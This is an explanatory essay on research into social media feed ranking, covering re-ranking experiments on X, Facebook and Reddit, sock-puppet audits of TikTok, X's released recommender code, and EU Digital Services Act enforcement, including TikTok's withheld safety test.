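Companies decide how long a user's instruction lasts, which weights a score uses and when to retrain a model. Outside researchers can still change what a person sees by reordering posts between the company's servers and the screen. A new ranking can greatly change a feed without changing its reader's opinions. These experiments can test both whether people saw different posts and whether the people themselves changed, for instance in how they feel about political opponents.

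### How a browser extension reorders a feed

Researchers re-rank feeds with a browser extension, an add-on that works much like an ad blocker. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. When someone opens a social network's website, the page requests posts from the company's servers. The extension intercepts the response and sends the posts to the researchers' server. Software there labels and scores each post, then sends back a new order, which the browser displays as if it had come from the platform.

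The extension can move a post down fairly easily by removing it and reinserting it once the user has scrolled, say, 100 posts further. Moving posts up is harder, because the extension can reorder only the posts the platform has already sent. If X's ranker picks fifty posts out of a few thousand, the extension can't promote a thoughtful post that ranked fifty-first. Some researchers therefore add posts from elsewhere, such as other participants' feeds.

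As with the feeds ranked by Schwartz's values, the extension changes only the list of posts that participants see. The platform's ranker still supplies the posts, and its objective is unchanged, so the old feed returns at the next refresh if a participant uninstalls the extension.

Over months, the two rankers may also affect each other. Re-ranking a feed changes the user reactions the platform records, so a long experiment measures the combined effect of the new ranking and whatever the platform has learned from those reactions.

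The method works in desktop browsers but not in phone apps. It also changes each participant's feed separately, so it can't show what would happen if everybody's feed changed at once.

Researchers can test whether re-ranking changes a list without recruiting anyone to read it. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used the viewing histories of 97 Americans and the videos that YouTube recommended to automated accounts with the same histories. The researchers asked three language models to reorder the recommendations. When told only to match a person's recent viewing, the models made the lists more relevant but politically narrower. Two of the three also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such videos before.

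The researchers then added an instruction to broaden the mix and demote those videos. This made them much less prominent with all three models, and the lists were still more relevant than YouTube's own. The labels were rough, since human judges agreed with only 62% of the "problematic" flags. Nobody watched the reordered videos, so the study can't show whether people would have changed.

### Moving hostile posts on X

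In the summer of 2024, during the American presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested their extension with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X. They described the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the final version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

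To choose which posts to move in people's feeds, the researchers used eight attitudes from earlier research on threats to democracy, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to any cooperation between parties and a biased reading of politically charged facts. A language model counted how many of the eight each political post expressed, and the software flagged posts with four or more. A post that merely mocks a senator might express one or two and stay where it was.

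The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, with 727 people in one and 529 in the other. In each, about half of the people, chosen at random, saw their normal feed for three days and then an altered one for seven. In the first experiment, the extension pushed flagged posts so far down that these users saw them only after a lot of scrolling. In the second, it added flagged posts that suited the user's own side, taken from other participants' feeds. The remaining people in each experiment were its control group. Their feeds kept the normal order but had the same delay of about three seconds when first loading.

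The results below are differences from the control groups. Warmth, anger and sadness are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Flagged posts moved down | Flagged posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
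| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The extension changed what people saw. Before the intervention, the average participant viewed 158 posts a day, of which 10.6%, or about 17, were flagged as hostile. The extension cut that number by 91%, or about 15 posts a day. It moved 85 posts a day per person, presumably because it also moved posts that the participant would never have scrolled to, so the number of posts moved overstates the change for the reader. The 91% figure depends on the same classifier that chose which posts to move, and any hostile post it missed stayed where X's ranker had put it.

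Participants' attitudes also changed, though less. Researchers measure warmth with a "feeling thermometer", on which 0 is very cold and 100 very warm. An improvement of 2.11 degrees is small, and its margin of error runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice as large. The second experiment strengthens the evidence considerably because it produced a change of similar size in the opposite direction. About three-quarters of participants reported noticing no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

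Cutting exposure by 91% and increasing it by 23% moved feelings by about the same amount, which is odd. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, the increase should have cooled them by only about half a degree (2.11 × 23.1 / 91.2). The measured change was 2.48 degrees, but its margin of error includes half a degree, so the mismatch could be chance. The added posts may also have had a stronger effect, since ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that they scored higher for hostility.

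The effect on mood didn't last. People felt less angry while reading the calmer feed, but when asked after the experiment about their emotions over the previous week, the groups gave similar answers. Beckwith writes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that it is unknown whether the warmer feelings towards opponents lasted, because the final survey came a day after the experiment ended.

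There is also some doubt about how much engagement X would lose. The 2024 manuscript reported no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog's account of the published version, however, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they reacted at a slightly higher rate to the posts they saw.

### Five rankers on three platforms

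A week of altered feeds on one network is weak evidence about other networks or longer periods. A much larger experiment ran on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the platforms' normal feeds or to feeds ordered by one of five new rankers. The team chose three of the rankers through a competition among researchers and picked the other two itself.

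All five tried to promote something good, while the X experiment had re-ranked only hostile posts. Several looked for "bridging" posts, which appeal to people on both sides of a divide or help them understand each other.

| Ranker | What it did | How far it changed the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Sorted posts and comments by qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Moved items by about 30% of the list's length on average |
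| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted points for insults, threats, outrage and similar traits | Also about 30% |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Swapped in posts that defy expectations about each party | Replaced the most political 20% of posts |
| Diverse Approval | Swapped in political and social posts predicted to interest both parties | Replaced all such posts, and added more if they made up under 15% of the feed |
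| Add News | Inserted news on topics the user already followed, from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | Added up to 15% of a day's posts and removed none |

The second ranker used this formula:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The team uses "persuasion" to mean a group of manipulative traits, such as fearmongering and stereotyping. Suppose a moving personal story ends in a furious attack on the other party, and a classifier scores it 0.6 for bridging, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.6 for toxicity. A plain, polite question scores 0.3 for bridging and 0 for the other two. Uprank Bridging ranks the story first, by 0.6 to 0.3. When penalties for persuasion and toxicity are subtracted, the story falls to 0.1 and the question ranks first.

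Diverse Approval used a language model to rate each post from 1 to 5, once as an average Democrat would see it and once as an average Republican would. A post needed at least 3 from both to pass, so one rated 5 and 2 failed. The team didn't systematically check whether real Democrats and Republicans agreed with these ratings. The researchers did find that a classifier for "nuance" responded mostly to the length of a comment, and they dropped it from both bridging rankers.

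For the two sorting rankers, 30% is a very large change. In a list of fifty posts, it means the average post moved fifteen places, while a random shuffle would move it about seventeen. The new order was therefore only weakly related to the platform's. If the two orders were completely unrelated, only about two of the platform's top ten posts would stay in the top ten.

How much reordering a feed changes what people see depends on how far they scroll. Someone who reads only the first ten posts sees an almost entirely different feed, while someone who reads all fifty sees the same posts in a different order, all chosen by the platform for its own reasons. The three rankers that added posts from outside the original fifty could change what people saw even if they read the whole feed.

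The supplement to the paper includes counts of the posts that were moved, added and removed, but not how much toxic or political material participants ended up seeing, which the team has left to a companion study. There is not yet a figure comparable to the 91% from the X experiment, so when a ranker has a weak effect on people, it isn't possible to tell whether they weren't persuaded by the changes to their feed or the ranker barely changed what they read.

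### What happened to the participants

The main measure was affective polarisation, or how much more people like their own party than the other one. The researchers combined two questions about each party, a feeling thermometer rating and a question about having friends who support it. They had registered in advance that they would pool all five rankers, so they could not choose whichever comparison looked best afterwards.

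Polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations on the combined index, which is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a new ranker was less polarised than about 51% of the control group, compared with 50% if the rankers had no effect. On the thermometer alone, the gap between feelings for the two parties averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by about 1.5, a change that just misses the 5% threshold.

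Piccardi's 2.1 degrees is the rise in warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues' 1.5 is the fall in the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other. Stray and colleagues nevertheless compare the two numbers and suggest that this line of research may be producing replicable results. About half of the fall in their gap seems to have come from people cooling towards their own party, which many people would welcome less than greater warmth towards opponents. If the thermometer gap divides in the same way as the combined index, warmth towards opponents rose by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect in Piccardi's experiment on X. Neither half is statistically significant by itself.

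The table below gives the results for each ranker. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and the last three columns are in minutes per day. A dagger marks results that pass the 5% threshold.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
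| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Individually, only Add News and the bridging ranker that also demoted toxic posts produced statistically significant reductions in polarisation. The difference between the two bridging rankers is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that demoting bad posts matters more than promoting good ones. All five estimates are reductions, which the researchers take as a sign that many kinds of ranker might work. This is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all five rankers were compared with the same control group. If that group happened to become slightly more polarised, every ranker would appear to reduce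 polarisation.

The team also registered ten main outcomes. If re-ranking had no effect on any of them, testing each at a 5% threshold would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, assuming the outcomes are independent. A strict correction would lower the threshold to 0.5%. The fall in polarisation, with a p-value of about 2%, wouldn't pass, but the small decline in users' reported experience of their feeds would, which makes it the best-supported finding from the surveys.

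I wouldn't dismiss the polarisation result for that reason, because the X experiment was an independent test and showed an effect in the same direction. The effect is most likely real but small.

The researchers found no effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for political violence and beliefs about how violent the other side is. Add News was meant to help people learn more about current events. Its users were no better than anyone else at telling true headlines from false ones, yet it had the largest estimated effect on polarisation.

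The experience score came from questions such as whether people had recently learned something useful on a platform, made a meaningful connection there or seen something bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers account for most of the decline. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts to people's feeds, and the second also removed political posts that users may have valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, adds that nobody had really tested the rankers on users beforehand, and that more news about the other side may just be depressing.

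### What the platforms would lose

Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook (about 7%) and 12 seconds on Reddit (about 11%), and rose by 19 seconds on X (about 11%). The extension recorded only desktop use, which averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and under two on Reddit.

These are huge numbers for a company. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced watch time by 0.5% at first, which was enough to make the change look doubtful. Facebook would be unlikely to accept a 7% loss because X had gained. The paper's subtitle describes less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is fair for the three platforms together, where the total fell by about 2% and the drop wasn't statistically significant, but not for Facebook alone.

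The gain on X still matters because it shows that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always hold people's attention as well as it could. The researchers don't know why X differed. A preference for kinder posts among X's users can't fully explain it, since Diverse Approval, which also promoted bridging posts, cut time on X by half a minute a day. Some of the changes may also come from people switching between computer and phone, which the extension couldn't detect.

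### Would the effect grow if a whole platform changed?

Stray and colleagues expect that a platform could reduce polarisation by more than their extension did, for three reasons. The extension couldn't re-rank feeds on phones, where most people use social media. People who become less polarised also tend to share less polarising posts, which would make their friends' feeds less polarising too. And creators would have a reason to make different posts.

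The argument about phones is the strongest. Someone who does 40% of their scrolling on a computer had at most 40% of it re-ranked. If the effect grows in proportion to exposure, re-ranking the rest would increase it from 1.5 degrees to about 3.7. Nobody has shown that the effect is proportional, but re-ranking more of the feed would probably increase it at least somewhat.

Creators would almost certainly respond to a bridging score, since BuzzFeed and the Polish parties changed what they posted when Facebook changed its weights. Their response could improve or worsen the results. Some would write more generously, while others would learn to add a personal story and a few respectful phrases to the same attack. If the "nuance" classifier had been kept, they would have learned to write longer comments. The experiment didn't test the classifiers against people trying to fool them, because its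 few thousand readers, spread over three platforms, were far too few for a politician to notice.

A better argument for these rankers is that they can run indefinitely. According to a review that Stray and colleagues cite, conventional ways of reducing hostility between parties, such as a conversation or a quiz, move the thermometer by 5.4 points on average, but there are serious doubts about how long the effect lasts. By the final survey in January 2025, most participants had used altered feeds for three to four months, long enough for the novelty to wear off. The project's summary calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The experiment doesn't support "permanent", because it didn't follow people after their feeds returned to normal, or "compounding", because the reported result is an average over two surveys and doesn't show whether the effect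 was growing.

The participants were also unusual. The researchers contacted over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 on recruitment. Fewer than 4% of those who completed the screening survey entered the study, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates with and without the new rankers, so the comparison between groups is probably sound. But people who keep a research extension for months may react to a feed differently from others.

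Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software for making feeds on Bluesky and related networks. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds that users can choose, so a bridging ranker there could select its own candidate posts instead of rearranging fifty that an engagement ranker had already picked.

### Taking the ranker away

A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, seems a more radical remedy than an extension because it removes the engagement score instead of correcting it afterwards. It also greatly changes what people see. In the 2020 election studies, it cut the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram and increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook.

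It did not make people less polarised, and neither did the other changes researchers tested with Meta around that election, including removing reshared posts, showing fewer posts from like-minded sources and removing political adverts. Stray and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Gauthier and others that switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Switching feeds had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions but no effect on affective polarisation.

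Replacing the ranker with a chronological feed has changed people's feelings about opponents less than the extension on X, even though the extension leaves the ranker running. The most likely reason is that a chronological feed orders posts by time, regardless of their content. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranker showed more hostility than a chronological feed did, so dropping the ranker should remove some. But hostile posts from followed accounts remain, people who post constantly take up more of the feed, and any demotion of unreliable sources disappears along with the engagement score. These effects may roughly cancel out. The extension moved only the posts that its designers thought would do harm.

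Showing people more content from the other side has effects that are just as unpredictable. Piccardi and colleagues cite one field experiment in which this reduced polarisation and another in which polarisation increased. A thoughtful post by an opponent and an insulting one both count as exposure to the other side, but they presumably have different effects.

Targeted re-ranking and chronological feeds may differ less in their effects than these studies suggest. The Meta studies took place on different platforms and during a different election from the extension experiments. The effects in the extension experiments are so small that a study could easily miss them, so a finding of no effect doesn't necessarily contradict a finding of one or two degrees. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, whom Beckwith quotes, warn against generalising at all: "What is true of Facebook might not be true of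 TikTok."

Platforms can rank feeds by criteria other than engagement or recency, as Piccardi (2025) points out in *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media*. Some proposals would make platforms offer chronological feeds or use them by default. These feeds have so far failed to reduce political hostility, which weakens the case for governments to require them for that purpose. There are other reasons to want them, such as that users can understand how they work and that they give the company less power over what users read.

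## How can outsiders check whether a constraint holds?

The extension experiments tested rankings that researchers built themselves. A constraint that a company says it has imposed is harder to check, because the company runs the ranker and holds most of the evidence. Researchers can set up sock-puppet accounts, which automatically imitate users and record what the platform shows them. Volunteers can donate records of their own feeds, and a company can release its code. Occasionally, researchers, courts or journalists get to see a company's internal experiments.

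| Evidence | List shown | Score maximised | What the model has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet accounts | Yes, for the users they imitate | Only by inference | Only by inference |
| Donated data | Yes, for the volunteers | Only by inference | Only by inference |
| Released code | Only the rules, unless outsiders can run the whole system | Yes, if it includes the weights and the company really uses it | No, without the model's parameters |
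| Internal experiments | Yes, for random samples of users | Yes, if the company changed the score for one group | Partly, if the company switched other safeguards off |

### A partisan skew on TikTok

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used sock puppet accounts to test whether TikTok treated supporters of the two main parties alike. Each week for 27 weeks before the election, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then six days watching the For You feed. Of 567 attempts, 323 succeeded, and those accounts received 284,093 recommendations.

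Three language models read the transcripts, which existed for about a quarter of the recommendations, and voted on whether each video was political and which side it favoured. An attack on Democrats counted as Republican-aligned, and the reverse. Each account then got a score from −1 to 1:

score = Republican-aligned share of its political videos − Democratic-aligned share

In an invented example, a Republican account gets 70% Republican-aligned videos and 10% Democratic-aligned ones. Subtracting the Democratic share from the Republican share gives a score of 0.6. A Democratic account gets 58% from its own side and 18% from the other, for a score of −0.4. Even-handed treatment would put the two scores equally far from zero. Here the Republican account gets 12 percentage points more from its own side than the Democratic account does, and 8 points less from the other side.

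The real gaps were about that size. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. These are presumably percentage points, since the measure subtracts one share from another. Most of the second gap comes from videos attacking the account's own party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts.

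To test whether Republican videos were simply more popular, the researchers built 48 models of what the feeds would contain if recommendations depended only on public metrics such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. The actual skew was well above what any of the models predicted, according to the team's own account in Springer Nature Communities, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*.

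### Why a skew doesn't reveal a hidden rule

The 48 models make it unlikely that public popularity explains the skew. But they couldn't include watch time, which only TikTok has data on and which its ranker weights heavily. If viewers from both parties tended to watch attacks on Democrats to the end, a ranker that maximised watch time could produce the same skew without any political rule.

The accounts' training may also have contributed. Eight of the twelve Democratic channels they watched belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels tended to belong to independent creators. If TikTok groups users partly by the kind of creator they watch, it may have placed the Republican accounts in a more active group. A real Democrat might also skip attacks on Democrats, but the accounts watched whatever TikTok showed them, which could have led TikTok to recommend more of them.

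Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the skew comes from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. Their evidence covers only the list of recommended videos, and a rule, a score weight or a learned tendency could each produce the same list. So could a ranker that treats every video alike but has more videos attacking one party to choose from.

A later audit found the opposite tilt, with feeds drifting towards left-leaning videos on US politics. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts, most of them in September 2025, before TikTok's American operations changed hands. The accounts used TikTok's website instead of its app and skipped videos that didn't match their interests, so the difference between the audits could be due to method. The change of government could also explain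 it. Democrats held the White House during the first audit and Republicans during the second, and both results would fit a ranker that promotes attacks on whoever is in power. Nobody has tested that explanation, but it would be a strange coincidence if a hidden partisan rule had changed sides after an election.

Donated data avoids some of these problems because real people have long histories and skip what bores them. Mozilla's study of YouTube's feedback buttons used data from volunteers. However, volunteers aren't typical users, and a donated feed reflects both the ranker's choices and the volunteer's own behaviour. Researchers can't separate the two by rerunning a volunteer's month with one habit changed, as they can with a cloned account. A good compromise is to give automated accounts the viewing histories of real people, as one of the YouTube re-ranking studies did.

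People's memories of what they saw are much weaker evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content from their own side. But the question covered the twelve months from March 2024, which included Donald Trump's election victory and return to office, when almost any feed would have shown more of him.

### Counting accounts instead of videos

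A large dataset can make a chance difference look certain. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) investigated complaints that TikTok secretly limits the reach of one side in political disputes. In April 2026, they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour, for a total of 556,946 readings. They then compared views per follower for the two sides of each dispute.

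The p-values below give the probability of a gap at least this large if the side an account took made no difference to its reach.

| What the test counts as one observation | Trump | Israel/Palestine |
|---|---|---|
| An hourly reading of a video | Too small for the software to represent | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| A video | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| An account | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The first and last rows use the same data, but the first appears to be overwhelming proof of suppression and the last shows no sign of it. A video with 50,000 views at noon will have about 50,000 at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost no information. The researchers calculated that 173,050 readings of relevant videos held about as much information as 960 independent videos. The videos came from only a few dozen accounts, so one popular creator can add hundreds of high readings to one side of the comparison.

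To confirm the problem, the researchers assigned the accounts to sides at random, so that no real difference could exist. Testing the hourly readings still produced a "significant" gap 95% of the time, while testing the accounts produced one 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The median pro-Palestinian account was 3.6 times larger than the median pro-Israel one, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. Most pro-Palestinian posts were in Arabic.

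However, the account-level result rules out only very large gaps, so TikTok could still be biased. The Trump comparison had just 31 accounts, and within its margin of error, a randomly chosen pro-Trump account could outperform a randomly chosen anti-Trump one about three times out of four. The study also found that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian posts got more likes, shares and saves per view. Ibrahim and Girmay plausibly attribute this to more enthusiastic audiences. But a ranker that rewards engagement should give such posts more reach, so equal reach is slightly suspicious.

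The election audit is less prone to this mistake because its main regressions adjust for similarities among videos shown to the same account or in the same week. Its effective sample size is closer to 323 than to 280,000.

### What X's code leaves out

Released code can let outsiders read part of how a recommender works instead of inferring it. When X published the code for its new system in January 2026, Leibniz-HBI noted that it lacked the training data, the final model and the score weights. The August release added the score weights, so outsiders can now read how X combines predictions, but the predictions depend on the trained model.

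Suppose posts praising party P draw replies from 6% of viewers and posts praising party Q from 4%. A model trained on X's logs will learn this difference from the posts' words and the accounts involved. With X's reply weight of 5, replies add 0.30 to the score of a P post and 0.20 to that of a Q post, so P posts rank higher. The code contains a single reply weight and doesn't mention either party. The code would be the same if someone had deleted half the replies to Q posts from the training data.

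A preference written into the code is easier to find than one the model has learned. According to Leibniz-HBI, earlier versions of the code openly favoured Elon Musk's posts, so anyone who read the relevant line could object to it. To find a learned preference, an auditor would need the model's parameters. They could then give the model pairs of posts that differ only in the party they praise, and compare its predictions. A difference would show that ranking by replies favours one party, though the predictions could still be accurate, since people may reply more to that party's posts. Someone would still have to decide whether the platform's stated values allow ranking that favours a party.

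Outsiders also can't confirm from the code alone that X runs what it publishes. Sock puppets (test accounts) can help, because outsiders can compare their feeds with the published rules. If the code limits repeated posts by one author but the feeds keep showing eight in a row, the feeds aren't following the published limit.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some evidence that companies would otherwise keep private. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. It doesn't require numbers, so a platform can disclose that watch time matters more than likes without saying how much more.

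The EU's Digital Services Act places stricter duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires them to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. This gives users an alternative and researchers a useful baseline, but it doesn't change the personalised feed. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess the risks their systems create, including their recommenders, and to take reasonable measures against those risks.

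Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit, which the platform pays for. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik et al., 2026) cites an analysis which found that these audits mostly use methods from financial reporting and IT controls. An auditor can use such methods to confirm that a company has a policy on harmful content and that a manager signed it, but they are less suited to checking a ranker that behaves differently for every user and changes as it learns. The reviews of Meta's housing adverts were better in this respect because they checked measured results against targets.

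Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks, and gives researchers access to data that is already public. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing access to public data.

The Commission began to challenge recommenders themselves in 2026. In February it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over its addictive design, including its highly personalised recommendations, and in July it issued others over the platform's protection of minors (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Also in July, it objected to features of Instagram and Facebook, including personalised recommendations (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Commission*).

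On 6 November, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, which describes "rabbit holes" in which people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it. TikTok can contest the findings, but could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue if the Commission confirms them.

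*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the alleged harm comes from repetition, which a filter that checks one video at a time can't prevent. Officials said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. This makes sense because the law concerns the feed's effects, which they could observe directly.

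The Commission also says that TikTok's methods for varying the feed are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that "not interested" stops working after a while. In the cloned-account study, however, the button's effect usually lasted. Outsiders can't work out why the two findings differ, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. The secrecy is sensible, but it means the public has to trust the regulator's audit much as it had to trust the company's.

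As a remedy, the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for rather than signals such as viewing time, which would change what the ranker maximises. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. A platform that ranks by a weighted sum could stop relying solely on engagement by adding a survey prediction with a weight of 0.001, which would barely change the order of the feed.

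### Adverts that the law doesn't count

The DSA also bans adverts that target minors by profiling. Solarova and colleagues tested whether TikTok complied in December 2025, using sock puppet accounts registered in Germany. They paired accounts aged 16 or 17 with accounts aged 20 or 21 that had the same interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. Over ten days TikTok showed the six accounts 7,095 videos, and a model classified 1,346 of them as commercial.

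The researchers measured profiling as

share of an account's adverts that match its interest − share of adverts on that topic seen by accounts of the same age with other interests

If 60% of the adverts shown to a beauty fan are for beauty products, and 10% of those shown to other teenagers are, the effect is 50 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence of profiling of minors in the adverts that companies buy from TikTok. But influencers' paid promotions and brands' own posts matched the minors' interests closely, with an effect five to eight times as large as for ordinary adverts shown to adults. The effect was strongest for promotions that creators hadn't labelled.

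TikTok appears to obey the ban as written. The law counts content as an advert only if the platform is paid to promote it, so the ban doesn't cover a video that a cosmetics company pays an influencer directly to make. TikTok's ranker personalises such videos like any others.

The legal gap is clear from the text of the law, but the size of the effect is less certain. There were only three minors' accounts, and one of them, the beauty account, saw 169 of their 265 adverts. The significance test treats each advert as a separate observation, even though all of an account's adverts depend on the same history. This is a milder form of the problem with hourly readings.

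### Switching a constraint off

The most informative test is to switch a constraint off for randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else. As in any A/B test, a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. When Facebook accidentally lost its demotions in 2021, the effects gave a rough idea of what such a test can reveal, but there was no comparison group.

The test can also show whether the ranker follows a value without the filter. In the earlier example, harmful posts made up 0.5% of the feed with the filter and 4.8% without it, so the reduction came entirely from the filter. If the share without the filter had been 0.6%, the score or the model would have been keeping out most harmful posts already. An outsider who sees only the filtered feed can't distinguish these cases.

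A randomised comparison can show that a ranker has an effect, but not why. Ibrahim and Girmay describe a 2022 study by Huszár and others that compared users of Twitter's ranked feed with a randomly chosen group whom Twitter had left without it. The ranker amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries, but the researchers found no significant link between an individual politician's party and amplification. Even with access to Twitter's own experiment, they had not identified what caused the amplification.

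In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to break up long runs of harmful content, but withheld the change from 10% of American users, about 15 million people, for up to a year. It wanted to test whether the safer feed was less "sticky", according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's report on a confidential company document. According to Fortune (2026), the document called the decision "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to measure how the change affected the number of people who open the app each day.

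One of the people without the safeguard was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, who entered the test in January 2022 and died by suicide the following month. TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles without breaking its rules, and almost 10% did break them. Even a perfect filter for rule-breaking videos would have left most of that feed, which is why the withheld safeguard mattered. No one can tell from a single account what the safeguard would have changed for him. Comparing the two groups could show how much it changed feeds in general, but the document is under court seal.

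The ethical objection is that TikTok withheld a protection from people who hadn't agreed to take part, some of them children. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (*Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children*), two US senators accepted that testing for effectiveness is common practice but objected to the focus on engagement and the inclusion of minors. New York's attorney general has added the experiment to a lawsuit. In response, TikTok confirmed that some users in its tests keep "the original experience" but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*).

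New York also alleges that thousands of users who turned on safety tools, such as one for resetting recommendations, got versions that didn't work (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). If this is true, it is worse than the larger test, in which people only lacked a protection, because these users would have believed they had the protection they asked for and had less reason to protect themselves in some other way.

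Some testing is reasonable, because a company may not know whether a safeguard works before a trial, and any gradual rollout makes some users wait. But the size of TikTok's group is hard to justify on safety grounds. If a safeguard halves the share of users who get a long run of sad videos, from 2% to 1%, a test with about 2,300 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a small loss of visits takes far more people. If 60% of users open the app on a given day, detecting a fall to 59.7% would take about 420,000 people in each group. With 15 million people in the smaller group, a company could detect a change of about 0.04 percentage points, which is precision it would need only for measuring the commercial effect.

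A less objectionable test would use a few thousand adults who had agreed to it, last for weeks instead of a year, and stop early if the unprotected group fared clearly worse. For content that might be dangerous, a company could avoid exposing anyone by calculating the feed each person would have seen without the safeguard and having reviewers examine a sample of those feeds. This would measure how much harmful content the safeguard blocks, though not how people would have felt or behaved after seeing it.

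Companies have their own objections. A test of a safeguard can reveal how much it reduces engagement, which competitors and investors would like to know, and details of how the safeguard works could help people evade it. The results can also become evidence in court, as TikTok's have, which gives companies a reason to stop running such tests or recording what they find. A regulator could counter this by requiring the tests, limiting who may take part, and collecting the results itself.
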